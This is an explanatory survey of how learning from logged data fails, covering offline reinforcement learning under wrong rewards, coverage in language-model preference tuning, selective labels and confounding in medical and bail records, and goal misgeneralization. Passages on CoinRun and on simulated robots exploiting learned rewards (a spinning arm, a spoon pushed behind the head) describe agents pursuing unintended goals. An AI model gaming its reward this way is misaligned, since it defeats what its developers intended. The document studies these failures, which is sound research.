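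This "survival instinct" differs from copying because it accounts for where an action leads. The pessimistic algorithm avoids an action that leads to situations missing from the log, even if the action itself is common in the log and copying would reproduce it.

The hopper logs have the same feature as the grid, since a run ends when the robot falls. The table gives the average length of a run, which is capped at 1,000 steps. All the trained policies come from ATAC, one of the more pessimistic algorithms tested.

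| Source of the log | Logged runs | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 22 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Moderately good policy | 457 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Mixture of policies | 197 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Expert | 973 | 999 | 1,000 | 997 | 995 | 999 |

In the first row, punishing the robot for staying up and moving forward kept it up twelve times as long as the true reward did. Much of the difference arises because Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the hopper falls when they prepared the logs with wrong rewards. If those steps had stayed in, the hopper could have fallen and still stayed within the data. With the same steps deleted, the true reward also gave 567 steps.

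They also tuned the algorithm separately for each log and each type of reward, testing up to four settings in the simulator and keeping the one with the best true score. The true reward therefore had some influence on the reported policies, but not through the training data.

Other algorithms were less robust. When the widely used algorithm CQL was trained on the expert's log with zero or random rewards, the resulting policy fell after about 20 steps, compared with 907 steps when it was trained with the true reward.

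### When a wrong reward is harmless

The hidden constraint helps only if staying within the data leads to good behaviour. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. Formally, every policy that nearly maximises the wrong reward while staying within the data's support must also score close to the best possible under the true reward. Data from an ideal expert meet this condition, because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Data from poor policies can also meet it if bad runs end early, as in the grid.

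Logs from the simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, have no such bias, because every run lasts 1,000 steps however badly it goes. Policies trained on these logs with wrong rewards usually did no better than policies that copied the data.

In 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues created the bias themselves. They marked each success as a final state, which the algorithm treats as lasting forever, and cut off failures after 500 steps. With negated rewards, failed runs lasted longer and so collected more reward than successful ones. The two most pessimistic algorithms still generally matched or beat copying. Without the success marker, all runs would have had the same length and the bias would mostly have disappeared.

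Deliberately omitting data can also make a policy safer. In another set of tasks, researchers deleted every logged step with a safety cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. In a task where a simulated robot must reach a goal, this method gave a cost of 0.94, compared with 0.98 for the best specialised safety method. It failed in a task that involved moving in circles, with a cost of 2.79 against 0.69. The approach works only if some safe policy can stay within the remaining data.

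The delivery robot shows why broader data can make a wrong reward more harmful. Suppose it has its original reward, with no term for the vase, and its log contains only careful runs along the long route. A pessimistic robot takes the long route, so the vase survives. If someone adds runs along the short route, in which the vase breaks, the data then cover both routes. The short route earns more, so the robot starts breaking vases. The same extra runs would have been useful if the reward had counted breakage.

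The results from the mixed hopper log fit this account. Many policies generated the log, so a new policy could stay within the data in many ways, including by staying upright without making much progress. ATAC kept the hopper upright for more than 900 steps on average with each wrong reward, but policies trained on wrong rewards generally scored lower than those trained on the true reward.

The hidden constraint keeps a policy near whatever the data contain, so a bias in the data can also work against what people want. Li and colleagues warn that in such a case even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour, and that changing the reward would not easily overcome social biases in logged data.

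### Coverage in preference tuning

The same problem arises when developers train language models on human preferences. The data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Direct methods such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) train the model on these pairs alone. Online methods first train a reward model on the pairs, then use it to score new responses from the language model and train the language model on those scores.

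Both are meant to keep the model close to a reference model, usually the version before preference training. The standard measure of how far the model has moved is the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new model to its probability under the reference, averaged over the new model's own responses. A setting β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence.

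In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that the two approaches need different coverage. Their counterexample has three possible responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. DPO represents each response's reward by how much the model has raised or lowered its probability, so an error in the reward is also an error in the probability. Suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of both known responses by 0.1. The comparison between them is still correct, so the error doesn't show up in the pairs.

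If β is 1, however, the two responses together now have only 90.5% of the probability, and the third can receive the other 9.5%. If β is 0.1, the third can receive 63%. The third response may be terrible, and the KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never produces that response.

Song and colleagues show that DPO can rule this out only with global coverage, which means that the coverage ratio is bounded for every possible policy. An online method needs a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. It measures that divergence on responses the new model writes, so it detects a drift towards the third response. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the divergence cannot exceed 2R/β.

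Keeping the KL divergence from the reference model small protects less than pessimism does. A model could give 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million times, and the KL divergence could still be only about 1.06, even though the coverage ratio would be 100,000. Language models give every possible response at least a tiny probability, so in practice huge ratios are more of a danger than infinite ones. Explicit pessimism would need the data to cover only one good policy, but Song and colleagues note that the known algorithm for it requires too much computation to run on language models.

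A compromise called HyPO trains on the preference pairs, as DPO does, but also measures the KL divergence on the model's own unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference ones 50.5% of the time, against 44.4% for DPO. The KL divergence was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. HyPO still won less often than PPO, a standard online method, and all of these models are small by current standards.

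Developers sometimes want a model to move beyond its data. Song and colleagues describe a model in which three responses share features, with the second halfway between the first and the third. All three start with a probability of one third. Suppose the data contain only the first two, and people prefer the second. Training shifts weight from the first response's feature to the third's. After a shift of 1 unit, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response has become less likely, and the third, which nobody rated, now has most of the probability. This is a good result if people would like the third response even more than the second, but a mistake if the trend does not continue that far, and developers cannot tell which is true from the preference pairs.

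### Training that shrinks its own coverage

An online method collects new data from the model's own responses throughout training. If the model stops producing a response, that response disappears from the data, so training can create a coverage gap that did not exist at the start.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that this can happen even while the reward rises. They measured coverage by the average number of attempts a model needs to produce an optimal response, which is 6 if one response in six is optimal. They studied REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from which PPO and GRPO derive. It adjusts the model in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

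In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each response, and each update changes that score in proportion to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. A common, nearly optimal response can therefore gain faster than a rare, optimal one. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has a probability of 1/6, a second earns 0.99 and has a probability of 2/3, and a third earns 0 and has a probability of 1/6. After six updates with a step size of 1, the average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.92, but the probability of the best response falls from 16.7% to 13.8%.

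The fall in this example is small, but Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the model starts with a coverage of 6 or better and the best response then becomes exponentially rare. REINFORCE almost stops improving because the best response barely affects the update. The number of updates needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε.

The analysis computes the update exactly, so the failure does not come from sampling too few responses. If one in six of the original model's responses is optimal, drawing 25 and keeping the best would yield an optimal response about 99% of the time.

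A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the highest reward, but a weak penalty pulls the model back only after the best response has become very rare. A strong penalty would preserve coverage but keep the model from improving much.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to use a strong penalty and regularly reset the reference to the latest version of the model. Each round makes a small, safe improvement, and the improvements add up. If each round is accurate enough, then for most prompts the model always stays at least half as likely as the original to produce an optimal response. In their constructed case, the number of updates grows only as roughly 1/ε³.

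The collapse theorem describes a worst case, and the guarantees for complete algorithms assume a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. Neither shows how often ordinary training loses coverage in this way.

In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) measured a similar loss in robots that learn by copying demonstrations. They compared a robot's average success rate with the share of starting positions from which it succeeded at least once in many attempts. Late in training, the average could keep rising while that share fell.

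A robot's average success rate can rise even as it stops succeeding from harder positions. Suppose it succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 10% from another, for an average of 30%. With 32 attempts from each, it will almost certainly succeed at least once from both. If the rates change to 70% and 0%, the average rises to 35%, but the robot never succeeds from the second position.

The loss affected later training. Sun and colleagues took an earlier and a final version of a robot policy, which had similar average success, and retrained each on the original demonstrations plus its own successful runs. On a threading task, the earlier version then averaged 37.1% success and the final version 32.1%. The final version's successful runs came from fewer starting positions, so its new training data contained less about the hard ones.

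## Outcomes recorded only for some choices

An estimate of an action's effect can be wrong even when the log contains thousands of uses of that action. Suppose an action does harm (0) or good (1) equally often, so its true average is 0.5, but the log includes 90% of the good outcomes and only 20% of the harms. Out of 1,000 uses, the log includes 450 of the 500 good outcomes and 100 of the 500 harms. The average of the recorded outcomes is 450/550, or about 0.82.

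This is selection bias, and more records of the same kind do not remove it. The usual 95% margin of error around 0.82 shrinks from about 0.03 after 1,000 uses to about 0.001 after a million, but the estimate is still wrong. If the log had instead missed 45% of all outcomes at random, a million uses would have given an average very close to 0.5. Penalizing rarely logged actions doesn't help either, because this action is common. With a penalty of 1/√n, it would still score 0.78 after 1,000 uses and rank above a fully recorded action worth 0.7.

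An outcome can be missing from a log because of the choice made or because of the outcome's own value. A log that records every outcome can also mislead if whoever made the choices relied on facts it leaves out. Real logs often combine these faults, but each needs a different repair.

### Outcomes that a decision hides

A court learns whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant before trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this gap in the data its name in machine learning. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

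Suppose 100 defendants have identical court records. The judge detains 40 who gave evasive answers about where they live, 30 of whom would have missed their hearings if released. The judge releases the other 60, and 6 of them miss theirs. The failure rate in the log is therefore 10%, though the rate for all 100 would be 36%. A program that uses only the court records would predict 10 failures if everyone were released, but there would be 36. If the judge had picked the 40 at random, the rate among those released would have been about 36%, and the missing outcomes would have done little harm.

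Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for comparing an algorithm with judges when some outcomes are missing. It requires judges who differ in leniency and who receive cases more or less at random. In an invented example, judge A releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss their hearing. Judge B releases 70 of 100, and 12 miss it. The algorithm ranks A's 90 released defendants by predicted risk, and the analyst removes the 20 riskiest. The remaining 70 all have known outcomes. If 9 of them miss their hearing, the algorithm does better than judge B while detaining the same number of people.

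This kind of comparison, applied to real bail records, showed that algorithms can outperform some judges, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). But contraction cannot score an algorithm that would release any of the 10 people whom judge A detained, because their outcomes are still unknown.

A deployed model can create the same gap in its own data. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts a case only if its score reaches a threshold, and outcomes are recorded only for accepted cases. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. It estimates 85% for one group, whose true rate is 70%, and 60% for another, whose true rate is 90%. The lender makes loans to the first group, sees the losses and stops. It never lends to the second, so no new records can correct that estimate.

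*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that statisticians have long studied this problem in medicine as "verification bias", which arises when only patients selected for a definitive test get a definite diagnosis. Training sets can make the bias worse by counting untested patients as healthy, a practice that *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) examines. If 10% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other regardless of symptoms, the labels will show rates of 8% and 4%. A model trained on these labels learns to predict half the risk for people in the less tested group.

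### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one system learned the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

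The rule accurately described the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought that people with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and sought care sooner. Both explanations rest on medical judgement rather than on an experiment that separated their effects.

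To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs to know a patient's chance of dying at home. For asthma patients, the records mostly showed the chance of dying in intensive care. Adding a column for treatment would not have provided the missing information if nearly every asthma patient had received the same treatment.

Suppose, using invented figures rather than the study's, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% die without it. With intensive care, 50 of every 1,000 die. The model predicts a 5% risk for all of them. If the hospital sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%, it sends all 1,000 home and 200 die.

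New records might reveal the mistake after 150 extra deaths. But suppose the hospital learns of only 20% of the deaths at home and 90% of the recoveries, as in the opening example. It would then have records of 40 deaths and 720 recoveries, a death rate of 5.3%, so the model's prediction of 5% would look correct.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The team could have fixed the asthma pattern, but worried that the networks had probably learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, because pregnant women also get aggressive treatment.

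Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model adds up separate risk curves for single features and some pairs of features, so an expert can inspect and redraw each curve. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The model was slightly more accurate than the less readable ones they tried.

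Editing has limits, though. Setting the asthma curve to zero makes asthma neutral, which still understates the risk if asthma is dangerous without treatment. The right positive value has to come from outside the records. An expert also has to notice that a curve is wrong, as the doctors did with the asthma rule because they already knew about asthma's risks.

Missing values in these records also reflect doctors' decisions. The model predicted lower risk for patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, apparently because doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy. That pattern holds only while doctors keep ordering the test the same way.

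### Outcomes missing because of their value

In the bail example, the judge's decision determines whether the outcome is recorded. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) studies logs in which the outcome itself affects whether it is recorded. For instance, patients whose symptoms are worsening may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire. Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a record depends on the outcome even among cases with the same situation and the same action.

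The bias can go in either direction. In online advertising, software easily records that a customer bought nothing, but it loses the link between an advertisement and a sale when the customer starts a purchase on a phone and finishes it on a computer. This is more common with expensive purchases, so a system trained on these records would undervalue the advertisements that lead to the largest sales.

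### Choices based on facts outside the log

Hidden confounding occurs when something not recorded in the log affects both the choice and the outcome. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient's socioeconomic status, which can affect both the treatment and the recovery.

An unrecorded reason for a choice can make a good treatment look harmful even when every outcome is in the log. Suppose a drug raises survival from 40% to 50% for severely ill patients and from 80% to 90% for mildly ill ones. A doctor sees how ill each patient is but doesn't record it, and gives the drug to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. In the log, 58% of treated patients survive, compared with 72% of untreated patients.

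- With the drug: 40 severe and 18 mild patients survive, or 58 of 100
- Without the drug: 8 severe and 64 mild patients survive, or 72 of 100

In the log, the drug appears to lower survival by 14 points, though it raises every patient's chance by 10. An algorithm that learned from these records would withhold the drug. Adding a column for severity would solve the problem, because the analyst could then compare patients who were equally ill.

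Huang and Wu (2024), in *Robustly Improving Bandit Algorithms with Confounded and Selection Biased Offline Data*, note that adjusting for confounders is usually not enough to recover an action's effect if the sample is also selective. The bail log is selective, and it is also confounded because the judge hears the evasive answers but the program has no record of them.

### What the log leaves open

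The action in the opening example has 450 recorded good outcomes, 100 recorded harms and 450 blanks. If every blank is a good outcome, the action's true average is 0.9. If every blank is a harm, it is 0.45. Both cases produce the same log, so no calculation from the log alone can determine which is true.

Even the ranking of two options may be impossible to determine. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, describes a population in which 25% of outcomes are visible, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half of the visible cases. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the first predictor is wrong for 12.5% of the population and the second for 87.5%. If they are all 1, the two error rates are reversed.

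The range from 0.45 to 0.9 assumes only that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Mansouri narrows such ranges by assuming that the odds of an outcome among hidden cases differ from the odds among similar recorded cases by at most a factor Γ. The recorded odds of a good outcome here are 4.5 to 1. With Γ = 2, the hidden odds lie between 2.25 and 9 to 1, and the overall average lies between about 0.76 and 0.86. This range excludes the true average, 0.5. The hidden cases consist of 50 good outcomes and 400 harms, so Γ would have to be at least 36 for the range to include the truth. Γ has to be chosen from knowledge of how the records were made, because nothing in the log shows whether 2 or 36 is right.

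Bounds on an action's value can still be useful when the data don't determine the exact value. Huang and Wu calculate bounds for each action from a biased log, using an assumed causal diagram, and give them to an agent that can try actions. The agent can skip any action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound and try only the rest.

### Reweighting and filling in blanks

Reweighting makes each recorded outcome stand in for similar ones that are missing. A harm has a one-in-five chance of being recorded, so each recorded harm counts five times, and the 100 recorded harms count as 500. A good outcome has a 90% chance of being recorded, so the 450 recorded good outcomes also count as 500 (450 / 0.9). The reweighted average is 0.5.

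But the analyst can't work out the rates of 20% and 90% without knowing the missing outcomes. The log shows only that 55% of uses have an outcome, and giving every record the same weight of 1/0.55 leaves the average at 0.82. Ordinary reweighting therefore assumes that the chance of an outcome being recorded depends only on facts in the log, and that every kind of case has some chance of being recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under these two conditions, but only bounds when judges may know more than the log contains. The disease labels from earlier meet both conditions, so dividing 8% by 0.8 and 4% by 0.4 gives the correct 10% for each group.

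Analysts can also infer missing outcomes from the decisions themselves. If many decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case, an analyst can assume that the outcome would have been bad and label the case accordingly. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) recommends learning from such labels when the consistency is likely to come from expertise, though shared prejudice would produce the same pattern in the data.

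*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) asks experts to estimate how patients would have recovered when treatment decisions left the outcome unknown. It evaluates models on these patients separately from patients whose outcome is certain.

Finding the missing outcomes is better when possible. If somebody followed up a random 45 of the 450 blanks, about 5 would turn out good and 40 harmful, and the estimated average would be close to 0.5. A well-chosen sample can narrow the bounds faster than a random one. In a test on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some outcomes and then recovered those that removed the most ambiguity for their cost. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random selection. Outcomes that never happened, such as what a detained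 defendant would have done after release, cannot be recovered. Learning about them requires different choices in future cases, but Caruana and colleagues point out that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

### Later states as evidence

When an outcome is missing, what happens next may reveal something about it. Suppose 80% of patients are on their feet the next day after a good outcome and 30% after a harm. If recording depends only on the outcome, an analyst can estimate both rates from the recorded cases. The log also gives the next-day condition of all 1,000 patients, 550 of whom were on their feet. If g is the share of good outcomes, then

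0.8g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.55

and g is 0.5, which is correct.

Wei and colleagues extend this idea to decisions with many steps. They estimate a "bridge function", which assigns a number to each next state so that the numbers average out to the true reward. In the example, the number is 1.4 for patients who are on their feet and −0.6 for those who are not. The average is 1 after a good outcome (0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6) and 0 after a harm (0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6). The method fills each blank with the number for that patient's next state. The 450 filled-in blanks add up to 50, the number of good outcomes among those patients, even though no single patient can have an outcome of 1.4.

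This depends on several assumptions. Among cases with the same situation, action and outcome, the next state must be unrelated to whether the log records the outcome. That fails if patients fill in the form the next day and only those on their feet do so. Every possible reward must also have some chance of being recorded, since otherwise nobody could estimate the 30%. Finally, the next state must differ clearly between outcomes. If the two rates were 52% and 50%, an error of one percentage point in the overall share would shift g by 0.5 instead of 0.02.

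Wei and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward at each step was how much the patient's organ-failure score fell. The records contained every reward, so the researchers deleted between 20% and 80% of the rewards, mostly low ones, and estimated the value of a treatment policy from the rest. The table compares the results with an estimate from the complete records.

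| Rewards deleted | Complete records | Later states | Reweighting | Blanks ignored | Blanks predicted from recorded rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

(The estimate from complete records changes because the policy lowers the dose after a missing reward.)

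Using later states gave the best estimate every time, but with 80% of rewards missing, that estimate was still more than double the reference. Predicting the missing rewards from the recorded ones gave worse estimates than ignoring the missing rewards. The predictions have the same bias as the recorded rewards, and errors can build up over the ten steps.

The test was also unusually favourable to the method. The organ-failure score is part of each patient's recorded state, so the next state contains almost everything needed to calculate the missing reward. A reward based on a quality-of-life questionnaire would be much harder to infer from the next set of blood tests.

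The next state can also help when the logged action is wrong. For example, a medical record may list a drug that the patient never received. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) uses the patient's later condition as evidence of the actual treatment. The method assumes that the recorded treatment is more informative than a random guess.

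## Features that never vary separately in training

Even a complete and unbiased record can leave the learner with a choice between explanations, as when every vase in the delivery robot's training rooms stands on a red rug and there are no other rugs. Suppose the robot learns a penalty v for hitting a vase and a penalty r for crossing a rug, and the log shows that a route through both costs 10 points. The log then determines only the sum:

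v + r = 10

Setting v to 10 and r to 0 fits every run, but so does setting v to 0 and r to 10. Another million runs in similar rooms would give the same equation.

Developers usually hold back some data to test whether a system has learned more than its training examples. If every vase in the training rooms stands on a rug and the test rooms come from the same source, the test vases stand on rugs too, and a robot that avoids only rugs gets a perfect score. Even if one room in 1,000 has a vase on a bare floor, that robot is right in 99.9% of rooms. A test of 100 rooms has about a 90% chance of including no such room.

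### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

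This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward was correct in every training level, so the objective did not cause the failure.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple script that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably collected most of its coins by accident.

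The training levels were consistent with at least three goals: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right. To separate the last two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The critic had therefore learned to value reaching the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right.

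Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The amount of variation needed depends on the task, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied three similar tasks and found that ordinary training needed such variation in about 10% of levels for two of them and 1% for the third.

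### Rewards learned from preferences

In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Preference learning trains the reward itself on people's comparisons, so the reward can depend on the wrong feature. Under the usual model, the probability that a person prefers run B to run A is

e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is a run's total score. If B scores 2 points more than A, the probability is about 88%.

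*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this method on simulated robots that had to feed a patient with a spoon, reach a target with an arm, or scratch an itch. For each task, the researchers generated 324 runs by adding different amounts of random action to an expert policy. They used the task's true reward to label the better run in each of the 52,326 possible pairs, so the labels contained no human error. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

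They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, then judged both by the true reward:

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | True return: learned reward / true reward | Success: learned reward / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Reaching | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

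In the feeding runs, the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front, so the data contained few states with the spoon behind the patient's head. The true reward depends on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance. Suppose the signed distance is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. The two rewards would then be:

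| Spoon position | Minus absolute distance | Minus signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | 10 |

The first two rows are the same, so comparisons between runs in front of the face can't distinguish the two rewards. A policy trained on the signed distance is rewarded for moving the spoon past the mouth, and the robot did move it towards and even behind the head.

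This policy scored 277 points on the learned reward, compared with only 124 for the policy trained on the true reward. The optimization therefore worked, but the true return was low because it moved the robot into states where the learned reward was wrong. Extrapolation error similarly causes a learner to misjudge actions it hasn't tried.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher speeds, so the network learned a small positive weight for speed. If each unit of speed adds 0.1 to the score and speeds in the data never exceed 5, speed adds at most 0.5 and hardly affects test accuracy. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 would gain 10 points.

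The scratching robot moved the end of its arm in circles near the itch without scratching it. The learned reward gave too much weight to the movement of two joints and also favoured a signed distance.

### What helped and what did not

Tien and colleagues removed distractor features, which are inputs that the true reward does not depend on. For the reaching robot, these included joint angles and speeds. Removing them greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to how many remained. Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its main error involved the distance between spoon and mouth, which the true reward does depend on.

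As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, feeding success rose from 6% to 60%, but scratching success rose only from 0% to 1%. For the reaching robot, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% with more data, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Scratching improved sharply only when the researchers gave the network an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

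Preference learning did better on a simulated half-cheetah, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs. With 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward was roughly right. Preference learning can therefore work, but high test accuracy is weak evidence that it has.

Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the robot when its behaviour differed from the training runs, using a network trained to tell the two apart. The policy exploited errors in that network as well, and performance got worse.

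Reward models for language models have a similar weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how features such as a response's length or style can raise its score without making it better.

### Which feature wins

When two features fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on the learner and on what it has already learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that use simpler features or give reward more often. In one of their mazes, the goal during training was always a yellow line, so training gave no evidence of whether colour or shape mattered. When the test offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time.

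A small calculation with the vase and the rug shows how ease of learning can decide the matter. Suppose the robot predicts the penalty by multiplying each signal by a weight and adding the results. The rug fills more of the camera image, so its signal is 3 and the vase's is 1. Both weights start at 0, and training changes each in proportion to its signal until the prediction is 10. The weights end at 3 for the rug and 1 for the vase:

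3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10

The rug now accounts for 9 of the 10 penalty points. If a vase stands on a bare floor, the robot predicts a penalty of 1 and values the short route at 4 and the long one at 2, so it takes the short route and breaks the vase. Training does not correct this, because the error on the training rooms is already zero.

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. When a model learns an easy feature that predicts the next words, its error falls even if it has not learned deeper features. The proposed remedy is to train a small model briefly, find the examples it still gets wrong, and add more examples like these to the main training data.

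The amount of data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, including the rule used to predict them. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and saves 0.5 bits per example, while a complex one takes 100 bits and saves 0.6. The complex rule gives the shorter total description only after 900 examples. If pretraining has already taught the model most of the complex rule, so that describing the rest takes only 20 bits, 100 examples are enough. But if two features always occur together, rules based on them save the same amount per example, so the rule that takes fewer bits to describe gives the shorter total description however much data there is.

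More data can make a model less robust. In one of that paper's experiments, a network relied most on the robust feature when trained on a moderate amount of data. When trained on more, it switched to a more complex rule that also used features specific to the training environment.

Prior knowledge can change which explanation of its training data a large model adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, which expressed the preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.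 The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and chats together.

What a model represents before fine-tuning also affects what the model learns during fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied relations between subjects and answers in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The more linearly a model represented a relation beforehand, the better fine-tuning generalised to new subjects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. This evidence is correlational, but a preliminary experiment in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) directly varied the next training data for a partly trained 32-billion-parameter model. On one test, the choice of data steered the model towards either surface patterns or generalisation.

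A model can learn a pattern from a small share of its training data if the data contain no exceptions. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined Tülu 3, an open language model with public training data. Only 220 of its roughly 940,000 training prompts taught it that the research institute Ai2 had made it. Yet Tülu 3 sometimes attributed other companies' models to Ai2.

### Separating the features

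The natural remedy is to collect examples in which the features vary separately, and Murray and colleagues showed that this can work. About 250 of Tülu 3's training prompts asked when a person had invented something they did not invent, and the correct response was to deny that they had. Tülu 3 learned to deny true inventions as well, including Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod. Models trained with added questions about true inventions, or without the questions about false ones, denied true inventions less often and still rejected false ones more than 90% of the time.

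A few exceptions may not be enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese, because training rarely finds the exact best policy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can therefore end with this policy if it only gets within 0.01 of the best return.

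The proposed remedy is to train more on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. A robot that avoids only rugs has a regret of 0 in the original rooms. In a room where the vase stands on a bare floor, the robot earns −5 instead of 2, a regret of 7, so training would concentrate on such rooms. In the corner-cheese task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels separated the two goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

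But the method needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, a way to reach them, and a good estimate of the best possible return. In a task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

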